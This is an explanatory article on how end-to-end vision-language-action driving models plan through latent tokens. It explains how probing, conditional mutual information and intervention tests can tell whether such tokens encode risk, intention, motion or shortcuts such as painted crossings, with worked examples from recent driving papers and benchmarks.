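# Do latent tokens in driving models encode risk, intention or shortcuts? How probing and intervention tests can tell

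## How driving models plan through latent tokens

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network that takes in a car's sensor data and outputs a path for the car to follow over the next few seconds. Older self-driving software used separate programs to find objects on the road, predict their motion and plan around them. An end-to-end model learns these steps together, mostly by imitating recorded drivers. In the past few years, many designers have built such models around a vision-language model, a network already trained on large collections of images and text. They hope its general knowledge will help in situations that driving recordings seldom contain. The resulting model, called a vision-language-action (VLA) driving policy, takes in camera images, route information and often text, and outputs a driving trajectory.

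Many of these policies do part of their planning in latent tokens. A latent token is a learned vector or discrete code, rather than a word, at a known point between the input and the trajectory. People can't tell what a token represents by reading its values. Designers say that these tokens encode risk, other drivers' intentions, or future motion. They may be right, but the tokens could also encode regularities in the training data that happen to predict what drivers do.

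### One frame, from camera to trajectory

Suppose the car the model controls, called the ego vehicle, is approaching a right turn, and a pedestrian is standing at the kerb. The model receives the current camera images, the ego state (the car's recent position, speed and acceleration) and a route command, here "turn right".

A vision encoder cuts each image into small squares and turns each square into a vector called a visual token. An image of 256 by 512 pixels, cut into 16-pixel squares, gives 16 × 32 = 512 tokens. Several cameras at higher resolution produce thousands, so designers often compress the visual tokens before passing them on. *ORION* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses 512 learned query vectors to collect relevant information from all the cameras, and 16 more to retrieve earlier road conditions and ego states from a memory of past frames. The ego state can also enter as plain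 text. In *OneVL* (2026), a VLA driving policy from a team at the carmaker Xiaomi, the prompt includes the route command, velocity, acceleration and past trajectory.

All these vectors, lined up in a row, go into a transformer, the stack of layers that makes up a language model. Each position in the row holds one vector, its hidden state, and every layer updates it by addition:

new vector = old vector + what the layer gathers from other positions + what it computes at this position

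In the gathering step, called attention, the layer computes a weight for each of the other positions and adds a weighted mix of their contents. The vector for an image square that contains the pedestrian may at first encode little more than edges and colours. Some layers later, information from that square can have reached positions far along the row. The same token therefore has a different hidden state at the fifth layer than at the twenty-fifth, and anyone describing what the token holds has to say at which layer. In most language models, a position can receive information only from earlier positions, so designers put latent tokens after the images and the text.

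The planner then turns tokens into a trajectory, for example eight future positions half a second apart. In some policies the planner is a small separate network, while in others the language model itself generates the trajectory piece by piece. The planner may also have a bypass path, which carries scene information to it without going through the latent tokens. If so, the latent tokens could contain a lot of information about a pedestrian that the planner doesn't use.

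### Four kinds of latent token

ORION has the narrowest link between its language model and its planner, a single planning token. The language model answers questions about the scene in words, and the last item in the template is a special token that combines information from the images, the history, the instruction and the answers so far. Small networks map this token's vector to the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution, and a decoder turns a sample from it into a trajectory. The planner produces six candidate trajectories, one for each possible route command. The planner receives no other information about the scene, so any information about the pedestrian that it uses must be in the planning token.

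*OneVL* replaces the chain of thought, the intermediate steps a language model writes before its answer, with six latent positions. Four "visual" positions are trained to support predictions of future images, and two "language" positions to support predictions of written reasoning. Adding new dedicated symbols for these positions made performance worse, so *OneVL* spells the two groups with 35 and 20 tokens, respectively, from the model's ordinary vocabulary. When the car drives, every prompt contains these same tokens. Only the hidden states at those positions can change from one frame to the next, so any information the positions carry about a pedestrian must be in those states. However, the image tokens remain in the same sequence, and the trajectory can draw on them directly, bypassing the latent positions.

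*DynVLA* (Shang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) represents upcoming motion as discrete codes. A separate network, the tokenizer, compares two successive frames, summarises the change in a few vectors and replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. The ego vehicle's motion has its own codebook, separate from the one for everything else, because a car moving forward and a leading car backing up can look alike on camera. On the road the next frame does not exist yet, so the VLA driving policy has to predict the codes for the coming steps before it emits its action tokens. The action tokens depend on both the codes and the current observation, so the policy could again bypass the codes. Because the codes are discrete, an experimenter can at least list them, count them and swap one for another.

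The last kind is a predicted future scene state, which *ForeDrive* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses. ForeDrive has an image encoder, a transformer that predicts the encoder's vectors 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds ahead, and a diffusion planner, which starts from noisy candidate trajectories and removes the noise. The planner takes the current image tokens as its main evidence and the predicted ones as a supplement, through a learned gate. Because the predictions are separate from the present scene, an experimenter can easily remove or exchange them. However, ForeDrive has no language model and is not a VLA driving policy, so findings about it may not hold for policies that contain one.

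### Why designers moved away from written reasoning

Earlier models usually wrote out their reasoning in words, and the most obvious drawback is delay. Shang and colleagues timed several versions of their policy on one graphics processor. It took 0.20 seconds per plan with no reasoning step, 0.37 seconds with motion codes and 3.04 seconds with a written scene description. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 5 metres in 0.37 seconds and about 42 metres in 3.04 seconds. The written description also failed to improve the policy's PDM score, a composite out of 100 for safety, progress and comfort. The policy scored 85.6 with no reasoning step, 85.3 with the written description and 87.2 with motion codes.

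The other complaint is that words describe geometry poorly. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of reasoning in driving models, point out that a trash bin and a stalled car are far apart in language but call for the same manoeuvre. In the most direct comparison, Fu and colleagues kept ORION's cameras, encoder and language model and changed only the form of the output, having the model write its planned trajectory as text. Its score in a driving simulator fell from 77.74 to 42.23 out of 100. With a special token and a very simple decoder, it scored about 70.7, so most of the gap comes from the use of text and not from the loss of ORION's more elaborate planner. This is evidence against writing coordinates as text, but weaker evidence against written reasoning in general.

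The evidence on that narrower point is mixed. In the *OneVL* experiments, written reasoning raised the PDM score to 88.29, from 87.47 for a model that answered at once, but it took 6.58 seconds instead of 4.49. Three latent methods taken from text-only language models scored lower than both, at around 84 to 85, and two of them were slower than written reasoning because they generate their latent vectors one at a time. *OneVL* avoids that delay by processing all its latent positions in parallel, and it scored 88.84 in 4.46 seconds.

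When designers replaced written reasoning with latent tokens, they gave up explanations that people could read, though not always believe. Tang and colleagues warn that a written explanation may be a story constructed afterward for an action that a separate planner produced.

### How researchers score a plan

In open-loop evaluation, the model receives a recorded scene and proposes a trajectory, which the evaluator compares with what the recorded driver did. The proposal never affects the model's next input. In closed-loop evaluation, the model drives in a simulator, so a small error slightly shifts the car's position and may produce a view that was absent from the training data.

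The usual open-loop measure is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between planned and recorded positions. Here are two plans with three waypoints each, where the first number is metres ahead and the second metres to the left:

| Time | Recorded | Plan A | Error | Plan B | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 0 m | (10, 0) | 0 m |
| 2 s | (20, 0) | (19, 0) | 1 m | (20, 1) | 1 m |
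| 3 s | (30, 0) | (28, 0) | 2 m | (30, 2) | 2 m |

Both plans have an average displacement error (ADE) of (0 + 1 + 2) / 3 = 1 metre. Plan A slows down slightly, while Plan B drifts two metres to the left, which on a narrow road can put the car in the oncoming lane.

A worse problem is that AD-MLP, a small network that receives the ego state but no images, reached state-of-the-art displacement errors on nuScenes, a popular driving dataset. *NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) notes that about 75 per cent of nuScenes scenes involve trivial straight driving. On the closed-loop benchmark that Fu and colleagues used, AD-MLP completed no routes successfully. The two kinds of evaluation can also disagree for models that use cameras. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, DriveTransformer, a planner without a language model, had a lower displacement error than ORION (0.62 against 0.68 metres)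 but a closed-loop score 14 points lower.

NAVSIM, the benchmark that Dauner and colleagues built, is a compromise. The model sees one real recorded moment and commits to a four-second trajectory. A simple simulation then moves the ego vehicle along it while all other road users repeat their recorded motion. The result is the PDM score (PDMS):

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC stands for no at-fault collision and DAC for staying on the drivable area. EP is progress along the route, TTC is time to collision and C is comfort. Every term lies between 0 and 1, and papers usually multiply the result by 100. If a plan makes 80 per cent of the achievable progress and is otherwise faultless, it scores (4 + 5 + 2) / 12, which is about 0.92, or 92 after multiplying by 100. If the same plan clips the pavement, DAC is 0 and so is the score.

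The evaluator scores each scene and then averages the scores, and *S2Planner* (2026) warns against recalculating the total from the averaged columns. Suppose one plan collides with a car, another leaves the road, and both are otherwise perfect. Each scores 0, so their average is 0, but multiplying the averaged terms (0.5 × 0.5) would give 0.25, or a score of 25.

NAVSIM draws on 120 hours of real driving, with about 103,000 training samples and 12,000 test samples. Dauner and colleagues removed the easy scenes. A rule that just holds speed and heading scores 79 on the unfiltered data and 22 on the filtered data, against 95 for the human drivers. The filtering makes it harder to do well from the ego state alone. But the model plans only once per scene, so, as *BLUE* (2026) observes, the benchmark does not capture errors that compound. Some designers also train on the score itself. Shang and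 colleagues used it as a reward in a last round of training that raised DynVLA's score from 87.2 to 91.7, and some of that gain probably does not reflect better driving.

NAVSIM v2 has an extended score, EPDMS, which adds terms for driving direction, traffic lights, lane keeping and a further measure of comfort (*SparseDriveV2*, 2026). It also has scenes in which the ego vehicle starts from a shifted or rotated position, to come closer to closed-loop conditions (*Driving on Registers*, 2026).

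Bench2Drive is a fully closed-loop benchmark that runs in the CARLA simulator on 220 routes of about 150 metres, five for each of 44 kinds of traffic situation. Its Driving Score is based on how much of the route the car completes, with deductions for infractions, and its Success Rate is the share of routes with a perfect score. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) calls it a "training" benchmark because the models have already seen the test towns. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) adds that routes this short reveal little about long-term planning.

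*WOD-E2E* (Waymo, 2025) provides a dataset of rare events, with 4,021 segments of real driving, about 12 hours in total, showing situations that occur less than 0.03 per cent of the time. The dataset is open-loop, but its Rater Feedback Score is based on human raters' preferences, so the recorded trajectory is not the only right answer.

All of these scores evaluate the planned trajectory, not the latent tokens. In the right-turn example, if a latent token changes as the pedestrian reaches the kerb and the planned trajectory slows, the token may have tracked the pedestrian. But it could also have tracked the painted crossing, the ego vehicle's speed, which was already dropping, or the route command, since drivers slow for right turns whether or not anyone is waiting. These things mostly occur together in the recordings, and a plan that slows for any of them can get the same PDM score, so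 the score cannot show which one the token tracked.

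## What it would mean for a token to encode risk, intention or a shortcut

Tang and colleagues, who reviewed 130 driving methods, think probing or intervention is needed to tell whether latent tokens encode risk, intention, affordance, motion or statistical shortcuts. A probe is a small classifier or regressor trained on a frozen model's activations to predict a chosen quantity. In an intervention, a researcher changes something inside the model and measures the effect on the planned trajectory. Tang and colleagues ran no intervention study in their survey, so they don't favour an answer.

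They do separate three properties that people often treat as one: grounding, action-faithfulness and closed-loop safety. Intermediate reasoning is grounded if it correctly reflects the scene, and action-faithful if the plan relies on it. It can be either without the other, since a planner could ignore a token that locates a pedestrian correctly, or steer by one that puts the pedestrian on the wrong side of the road. Closed-loop safety belongs to the whole system, so examining a token can't establish it.

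A shortcut can still pass for the real thing under this scheme. On ordinary recordings, a token that tracks the painted crossing and not the pedestrian can look both grounded and action-faithful. "The token encodes X" is therefore better split into three claims:

- **Information:** the token holds information about X beyond what the ego state and route command give.
- **Use:** the planner's output depends on that information.
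- **Robustness:** the relation between the token and X survives when the usual correlates of X are broken.

The first two have a long history outside driving. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) found in *Use and usability* that researchers in neuroscience, philosophy and computer science use "representation" in several senses. Some mean only that an internal state carries information about the world, others that the information is in a usable format, and others that the system uses it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed criteria for representation in language models, which *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) summarises as information, use and misrepresentation.

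Misrepresentation means that the state can be wrong. If a pedestrian token activates for a mannequin in a shop window and the car brakes, Harding's criterion lets us call that an error. Without it, someone could reply that the token correctly encodes "pedestrian or mannequin". *Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes that misrepresentation belongs in the criteria. For driving tokens, the dispute matters less if the experimenter defines X before running the test, because activating for the mannequin then counts as an error about X.

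### Measuring information and use

Write Z for the token, E for the ego state and C for the route command. The information claim is that this quantity, the conditional mutual information, is above zero:

I(Z; X | E, C) = H(X | E, C) − H(X | E, C, Z)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The formula measures how much seeing the token reduces uncertainty about X for someone who already knows the car's recent motion and route command.

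In a simplified example that ignores the ego state, a fifth of all scenes are right turns, and pedestrians wait in half of those and in 5 per cent of the other scenes. A token that only copies the route command then holds about 0.16 bits of information about whether pedestrians are waiting, even though it uses nothing from the cameras, but it adds no information once the command is known. A better token might let us judge, with 90 per cent confidence, whether a pedestrian is waiting at a right turn. This would reduce the uncertainty in those scenes from 1 bit to 0.47, so the token would hold 0.53 bits that the command doesn't provide.

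*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports an experiment showing this problem in text classifiers trained so that they did not use a particular concept. When the concept was uncorrelated with the classifier's main task, a probe for it scored about 50 per cent, the same as guessing. The probe's accuracy rose as the correlation in the data grew, because the probe was picking up the main-task feature.

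Mutual information also takes no account of how hard the information is to extract. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that an encrypted document has as much mutual information with its topic as the readable version. They measure only what a chosen family of probes, such as linear ones, can extract. Their method trains one probe on the baseline and the token together, trains another on the baseline alone, and subtracts:

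gain = performance(baseline + token) − performance(baseline)

For a driving token, the baseline would be the ego state and route command. Conditional probing measures how much better a probe predicts from the baseline and token together than from the baseline alone. Comparing a probe on the token alone with one on the baseline alone would be simpler, but the score would be too low for a token that holds only what the baseline lacks. In Hewitt and colleagues' tests on ELMo, a language model, the simpler comparison gave the top layer 0.16 bits of information about parts of speech, while the conditional method gave 0.20. Even when the gain is zero, the token may hold the information in a form the probe can't read.

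None of this shows that the planner uses the information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that early probing work largely took use for granted, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends treating probe results only as hypotheses for intervention to confirm. For the pedestrian, the use claim could be about this number:

effect = average of [v(z₁, s) − v(z₀, s)]

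Here v is the planned speed two seconds ahead, z₁ is a token state for a waiting pedestrian, z₀ is one for an empty kerb, and s is everything else the planner receives, held fixed. An effect of −2 metres per second means that the "pedestrian" state lowers the planned speed by 2 metres per second. Tang and colleagues add two conditions. First, the altered token must be a valid state, because an implausible one may produce a meaningless response. Second, the expected change should be defined at the right level. For high-level reasoning, this may be whether the vehicle yields, and it need not be an exact set of waypoints.

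Even if changing a token has a large effect on the plan, that doesn't establish what the token represents. Baker and colleagues cite the frog's optic tectum, a brain region that responds to moving dark spots and helps the frog catch prey. Scientists have known this for decades and still debate what the region represents. An experimenter who claims that a token represents pedestrians therefore needs to predict how the plan will change, not just show that it changes.

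To test the robustness claim, the experimenter measures the gain and the effect again on scenes where crossings, route commands and speeds are no longer correlated with pedestrians.

### How the claims come apart

If the planner has a path that bypasses a token, the token could track pedestrians perfectly, even in scenes with no crossing, yet replacing it could have no effect on the plan. That result would support the information and robustness claims but not the use claim.

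In the reverse case, a planner can't strictly use information that the token doesn't hold, but the experimenter measures the planner's response to a change in the token and can mislabel what that change represents. Suppose that pushing the token in one direction always makes the car brake, and a researcher names this the "pedestrian" direction. In normal driving, the token may move that way only when the route command is to turn, and never in response to pedestrians.

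In the painted crossing example, the claims about information and use both appear to hold. Crossings provide information about pedestrians that speed and route don't, so the probe improves on its baseline, and the planner slows when the token is active. Only the robustness claim fails, because the token stays inactive when a pedestrian steps out between parked cars with no crossing nearby.

Robustness can also hold when the information measure is zero. If every right turn in the recordings has a waiting pedestrian and no other scene has one, the route command fully determines X, and no token can add information about it. A token that tracks pedestrians and one that copies the command both score zero. They differ only once the experimenter removes the pedestrian from some right turns. A zero on recorded data may therefore be due to a lack of variation in the recordings.

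### Three meanings of risk

All these measurements need a definite X, and "risk" has at least three common meanings.

Time to collision is the gap to another road user divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, assuming both keep their present motion. The probability of failure is the chance that a given policy, starting from a given state, will collide or leave the road within a stated number of seconds. Researchers can estimate it by running the policy many times in a simulator while varying what the other road users do. Judged hazard is a person's rating of how dangerous the scene looks.

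These can differ for the same scene. Suppose the ego vehicle is approaching its right turn, 10 metres behind another car and moving 4 metres per second faster than it. A child holding a ball stands still at the kerb.

- The time to collision with the leading car is 10 / 4 = 2.5 seconds, which looks urgent. The child is standing outside the car's path, so the calculation predicts no collision with the child at all.
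- Avoiding the leading car takes a deceleration of only 4² / (2 × 10) = 0.8 metres per second squared, which is gentle, so the chance of hitting it may be close to zero. If the child runs out in 5 per cent of simulations and the policy fails to stop in a fifth of those, the child contributes 1 per cent.
- A human rater would probably call the scene hazardous because of the child and barely mention the leading car.

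A probe trained on time to collision would test for information about the leading car, and one trained on human ratings would test for information about the child. The failure probability would also change if engineers gave the same car a better policy, even in the same scene. A token could encode risk in one of these senses but not the other two.

*CausalDrive* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of its planner, which has no language model, without information about surrounding road users. This version's time-to-collision score was 24.0 points lower than the baseline planner's, but its score for avoiding at-fault collisions was only 3.6 points lower. These scores rate finished plans, not tokens, but they suggest that a label based on time to collision would mark many situations that never become crashes.

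### Whose intention, and to do what

By "intention", a designer could mean the route command, the ego vehicle's planned manoeuvre or what a pedestrian intends to do. At a right turn, for example, the route command is "turn right", but the planned manoeuvre may be "wait, then turn", and a pedestrian may intend to cross.

The route command is an input, so a token that only repeats it adds nothing beyond the baseline. The planned manoeuvre is more interesting, but labelling it from the model's own trajectory requires care. In a model such as ORION, the planner gets everything from one planning token, so that token must largely predict the plan. For another road user, the practical label is what the person goes on to do, for example stepping into the road within three seconds. This label misses pedestrians who meant to cross but changed their minds.

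In CausalDrive, Wei and colleagues give the clearest definition of intention for the ego vehicle. They divide driving into nominal intention, which is where the vehicle should go, and driving style, which is how it responds to others along the way by following, yielding or overtaking. They argue that the two can't be told apart from a recorded trajectory. A driver preparing to turn left and an impatient driver going straight on may make the same lane change.

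Their nominal trajectory approximates what the ego vehicle would do with every other road user removed:

τᴺ ≈ τ | do(A = ∅)

Here τ is the trajectory, A is the set of surrounding road users and ∅ means none. The "do" means setting A to empty while holding the route command, map and ego state fixed. This differs from selecting recordings of empty roads, which might come mostly from night driving or quiet suburbs. Wei and colleagues construct the nominal trajectory from a map. They find a lane that fits the command, follow its centre line, and set the speed from the current speed, the speed limit, traffic rules and the curvature of the path. This gives eight positions over four seconds. If the nominal trajectory goes 24 metres and the recorded driver stops for a pedestrian after 14, the difference of −10 metres counts as style.

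The definition has the advantage of being measurable, but it classes yielding to a pedestrian as style, though many people would call it an intention. It also weakens the information test, because nominal intention depends only on the route command, the map and the ego state. The baseline already includes the command and ego state, so a token could pass by encoding the shape of the lane. A claim about intention to yield needs its own label, such as whether the plan gives way to a particular road user.

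### Affordance and motion

*A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhong, Bai and colleagues, 2025), which deals mostly with robots, defines an affordance as a spatially grounded representation of the object properties that matter for a task and for interaction, such as a box around a graspable handle. For a car, the affordance of a patch of road could be whether the vehicle can enter it within the next three seconds without colliding or leaving the road. The answer depends on the vehicle as well as the scene, so a token that encodes only the width of a gap doesn't encode the affordance. A 2.2-metre gap is wide enough for a car 1.8 metres wide but not for a lorry 2.5 metres wide.

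Motion should be measured as the change in each road user's position relative to the road over a stated interval. A parked van also moves across the camera image when the ego vehicle drives past it, so a token that encodes only the ego vehicle's speed could predict much of this apparent motion.

Zhong and colleagues define a latent representation as a vector sequence that "encodes action-relevant information over a temporal interval". This definition is reasonable for their purpose of sorting models into types, but it can't be evidence about what a particular token encodes, because it assumes what a test would have to establish.

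### A shortcut is relative to something

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures arranged the same way. When the positions changed, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned the locations rather than the shapes.

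The researchers intended the network to use shape, but location also fits the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". To call a feature a shortcut, we must therefore name the variable we intend the model to use and a change in the data. A feature S is a shortcut for the intended variable X, under a given change, if the model relies on S and S predicts the right action in the training data but not after the change, while X predicts it in both.

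Take crossings as S and pedestrians as X, and assume for simplicity that the right action is to slow down exactly when a pedestrian is waiting:

| Scene | Recorded data | Changed data | Rule "slow for crossings" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at a crossing | 45 | 25 | right |
| Neither | 45 | 25 | right |
| Crossing only | 5 | 25 | wrong |
| Pedestrian only | 5 | 25 | wrong |

The crossing rule is right in 90 of the 100 recorded scenes and in 50 of the changed ones, while a pedestrian rule is right in all of them. The two rules give different answers only in the last two rows. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) bases its formal definition on such conflicting samples, and calls one feature a shortcut only relative to another. Under a different change, such as a move to a new city where people still wait only at crossings, the crossing would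 not be a shortcut.

A model may learn the crossing rule even if the pedestrian rule predicts better on the recorded data. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the answer from how available it is to the network, and examines how the two interact. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) adds that models tend to learn a shortcut when the relevant feature is harder to learn or noisier. A crossing is large, high in contrast and always in the same place, while a pedestrian may be a few dark pixels behind a parked van. The car's own recent speed is even easier to use, since the model receives it as a number.

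### A token can hold both

"Risk or shortcut" sounds like a choice between two answers, but a single token can combine them. Suppose a token's activation is

h = 0.7 × pedestrian + 0.3 × crossing

where each term is 1 if the thing is present and 0 if it is absent, and the planner brakes when h exceeds 0.5. The car brakes for a pedestrian away from any crossing (0.7) and drives past an empty crossing (0.3), so it passes every row of the table. Now let the pedestrian be half hidden, so that the pedestrian term is only 0.5. At a crossing, h is 0.65 and the car brakes. Elsewhere h is 0.35, and it doesn't. The shortcut causes harm only when the evidence for the pedestrian is weak, and a test that used clearly visible pedestrians would miss it.

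Reliance on a shortcut is therefore a matter of degree, and *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a study outside driving, gives a way to express it:

E[(h − y)²] = E[(h̄ − y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²]

Here y is the right answer, h̄ is the prediction averaged over the spurious feature, and E is the average under the conditions of use. The last term is the error that comes from relying on that feature. If y is 1 when a pedestrian is fully visible and 0 otherwise, and all four kinds of scene are equally common, the token's mean squared error is 0.045, half of which (0.0225) comes from the crossing. The equation holds only if the crossing is unrelated to the right answer once we know about the pedestrian. A feature that shifts between settings can also carry information that remains valid, a caveat given in the study about its own features.

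A token may also encode something that fits neither description. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a network can have a coherent, reusable concept that people have no natural way to describe. For example, a token might track a combination of road width, closing speed and visibility that works well in every setting but has no name. Probes for risk and for crossings could both partly succeed on such a token.

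Someone could object that relying on crossings is no fault if they predict pedestrians everywhere the car will ever drive. Human drivers sensibly slow down for crossings too, since a person may be standing out of sight. The objection has support in how researchers use the word "spurious". *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) examined 287 papers and found that 44 per cent treated a correlation as spurious because it fails to generalise, 36 per cent because it is irrelevant to the task, 28 per cent because it is harmful and 18 per cent because a human wouldn't use it, with some papers counted more than once. By the most common standard, the link between crossings and pedestrians wouldn't be spurious if it held everywhere the car drove.

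This seems right as a point about driving performance, and it follows from defining a shortcut by a change of data. But it is hard to know that the correlation never breaks. Pedestrians in unusual places are rare in recordings, so a crossing rule can look reliable over many hours of driving and fail in the few seconds that matter most. Once the policy drives, its actions also change the data it receives. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) describes shortcut solutions in behaviour cloning (learning by copying an expert). These have lower training and validation losses than the intended solution but fail badly when they control a robot or car.

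Even a correlation that held everywhere would not make the designer's label correct. Suppose an engineer builds a warning system on a token that is labelled "pedestrian risk" but actually tracks crossings. The system would raise alarms at empty crossings and give no warning when someone walked out between parked cars, even if the car had driven well until then.

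## What designers train the tokens to hold, and what decoders and ablations show

Designers usually label a token "future motion" or "scene geometry" based on how they trained it. Training adjusts a model to reduce a loss, a number that measures its errors. One part of the loss compares the planned trajectory with the recorded one. In many policies, another part compares something computed from the latent tokens with a chosen target, such as the camera image half a second later.

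Designers then support the label by showing what a decoder, a network that turns tokens into images or words, can reconstruct. They also run ablations, in which they retrain the model without some component and compare the scores. The four VLA driving policies below each have a different target.

### Future images and written reasoning

*OneVL* has two decoders that exist only for training. One receives the hidden states at the two language positions and generates a written explanation of the scene. The other receives the states at the four visual positions and generates the camera views 0.5 and 1 second ahead, as a sequence of discrete image codes. The total loss is

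L = L_c + 1.0 × L_language + 0.1 × L_visual

L_c is the error in the model's own output, mainly the trajectory. The other two terms are the decoders' errors. Each is the sum of −log p over the target, where p is the probability the decoder gave to the correct next word or image code. The visual term has a low weight because images are harder to predict, and its error could otherwise dominate training.

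The main model first learns to plan with the latent positions in place. The designers then freeze it and train the decoders. All the parts train together only in the last stage, when the decoders' errors change the tokens. The car does not use the decoders while driving.

According to *OneVL*, the two decoders ensure that the tokens hold structure that generalises rather than "superficial correlations". But the decoders train on the same kind of recordings as the planner. If pedestrians nearly always stand at crossings in those recordings, a token that tracks crossings will also help a decoder predict pedestrians. For NAVSIM, a vision-language model produced the written explanations from object and lane labels, and they end with a driving decision such as "maintain speed and turn left". The route command alone may be enough to predict "turn left".

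### Features from other networks

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LaST-VLA*, train 48 latent vectors to match the internal features of two large pretrained networks. Twelve vectors match VGGT, which recovers 3D geometry from images. The other 36 match Cosmos, a model of how video scenes develop, with 12 vectors each for short, medium and long spans of time. Small networks called adapters map the latent vectors to predicted features p, and the loss is

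L = λ_action × L_action + λ_motion × ‖p_motion − F_Cosmos‖² + λ_geometry × ‖p_geometry − F_VGGT‖²

where F is the feature that the pretrained network computes. In the first phase, the two matching terms have a weight of 1 and the action term 0.01. A mask also prevents the action tokens from attending to the image, so visual information can reach them only through the latent vectors. In the second phase, the designers swap the weights and remove the mask. A final round of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) mainly rewards the PDM score.

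So the model can bypass the latent vectors when it drives, but not in the first phase. It could learn to plan through them and later rely more on the image. The target is a set of vectors that no person can read, so "geometry" here means whatever the last layer of VGGT encodes.

### Changes between frames

Shang and colleagues train the tokenizer that produces DynVLA's motion codes with the loss

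L = L_image + 0.1 × L_map + L_codebook + ‖â − a‖²

The first two terms measure errors in reconstructing the next camera image and the next bird's-eye-view map. The third keeps the vectors close to entries in the codebook. In the last term, a is the ego vehicle's actual movement and â is a small network's estimate of it from the ego codes alone. This term helps separate the ego vehicle's motion from everything else.

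Each one-second step has four ego codes and four environment codes, drawn from codebooks of 64 entries. A code can carry at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits, so the four environment codes can carry at most 24 bits per step about everything that changes apart from the ego vehicle's own motion. The policy learns to predict two steps, or 16 codes, before its action tokens.

Half of these codes, the ego codes, are close to a rough draft of the plan. During training, they come from the recorded next frame, and the last term of the loss makes them predict what the driver did. If predicting them improves the policy's driving, that could be because drafting a plan helps, even if the policy has learned nothing about other road users. The environment codes are therefore the ones to examine for information about a pedestrian's motion.

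### How a code can absorb a distractor

Robotics researchers developed such codes to learn from videos with no record of the robot's actions. They hoped that a compact description of the change between frames would describe the action, but many things in a video change for other reasons. Shang and colleagues cite a finding from LAOM, a method by Nikulin and colleagues (2025), that distractors correlated with the action can confound codes learned without action labels. In that work, adding a small number of true action labels during training substantially improved control.

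Suppose a camera sits behind a windscreen and it starts to rain. The moving wipers change many more pixels than a distant pedestrian does, so a tokenizer can reduce its image error more by encoding the wipers. Drivers also slow down in rain, so a "wiper" code would predict slower driving in the recordings. A policy could then learn to slow down whenever it predicts that code, even on a dry day when the driver is washing off dust. Judged by planning scores, the code would look like useful information about motion.

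DynVLA has some protection against this. It uses the true ego movement as the action label for the ego codes. The map helps with the environment codes because wipers don't appear on it, so a code for wipers can reduce only the image error. But the image term has ten times the weight of the map term, and no label marks which environment changes matter to a driver.

When Shang and colleagues trained the tokenizer with images but no maps, the PDM score fell from 87.2 to 86.7. With maps but no images, it fell to 86.2, although those codes should contain the fewest visual distractors. The images may supply useful details that the map lacks, or they may supply correlates of good driving that happen to hold on NAVSIM, but we can't tell which from the score.

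### Proposed actions and what follows from them

*Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Tan, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) introduces LCDrive, which alternates between two kinds of token. It proposes one second of driving as ten action tokens, then predicts the surrounding traffic during that second as two world-model tokens, and repeats this until the plan covers five seconds. It makes two alternative plans this way, generating 2 × 5 × (10 + 2) = 120 tokens, before it outputs the final trajectory.

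The action proposals use the same vocabulary as the final trajectory, so anyone can read them by looking up each token's movement in a table. The world-model tokens have no such table. Their part of the loss is the squared distance from a target vector W̃:

L = L_proposals + L_trajectory + 0.1 × Σ ‖W − W̃‖²

To make the targets, the designers use an earlier version of the model to sample two trajectories for each recorded scene. They compute where the ego vehicle would be at each moment, express the recorded positions of up to 64 nearby road users relative to the vehicle, and compress the result into two vectors.

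This procedure limits what the tokens can mean. The other road users repeat their recorded motion, whatever the ego vehicle does. If a proposed trajectory pulls out in front of a cyclist, the target still has the cyclist riding on as recorded, so the token is trained to encode where the cyclist would be relative to the ego vehicle but not whether the cyclist would brake. The targets also leave out traffic lights and kerbs. In the last stage of training, the reward depends only on how close the final trajectory is to the recorded one, so the tokens may drift away from these targets.

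### What a decoder's output shows

A decoder can produce a convincing picture while using little information from the tokens. Both of *OneVL*'s decoders also receive the current camera image, and *OneVL* trains the visual decoder to predict future frames from that image alone before connecting it to any latent token. If the decoder later draws a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, that detail may come from patterns it learned about pedestrians near kerbs rather than from the tokens.

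This problem occurred in practice with DynVLA's tokenizer. When Shang and colleagues trained it without separating the two kinds of motion, the codebook collapsed, meaning that the tokenizer used few of the available codes. They explain that the decoder could recover much of the background from the current frame, so it hardly needed informative codes. Luo and colleagues try to prevent a similar problem by hiding random parts of the image from the adapters during training.

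A fairer measure would follow conditional probing and count only the improvement over a baseline, here the current image:

gain = L_visual(image only) − L_visual(image + tokens)

with a separately trained decoder for each term. Suppose that, at the spot where a pedestrian will appear, the first decoder gives the correct image code a probability of 0.6 and the second gives it 0.75. The tokens then contribute log₂(0.75 / 0.6), or about 0.32 bits, at that spot. It is best to calculate this separately for the regions that contain road users, because most of a driving image is road, buildings and sky.

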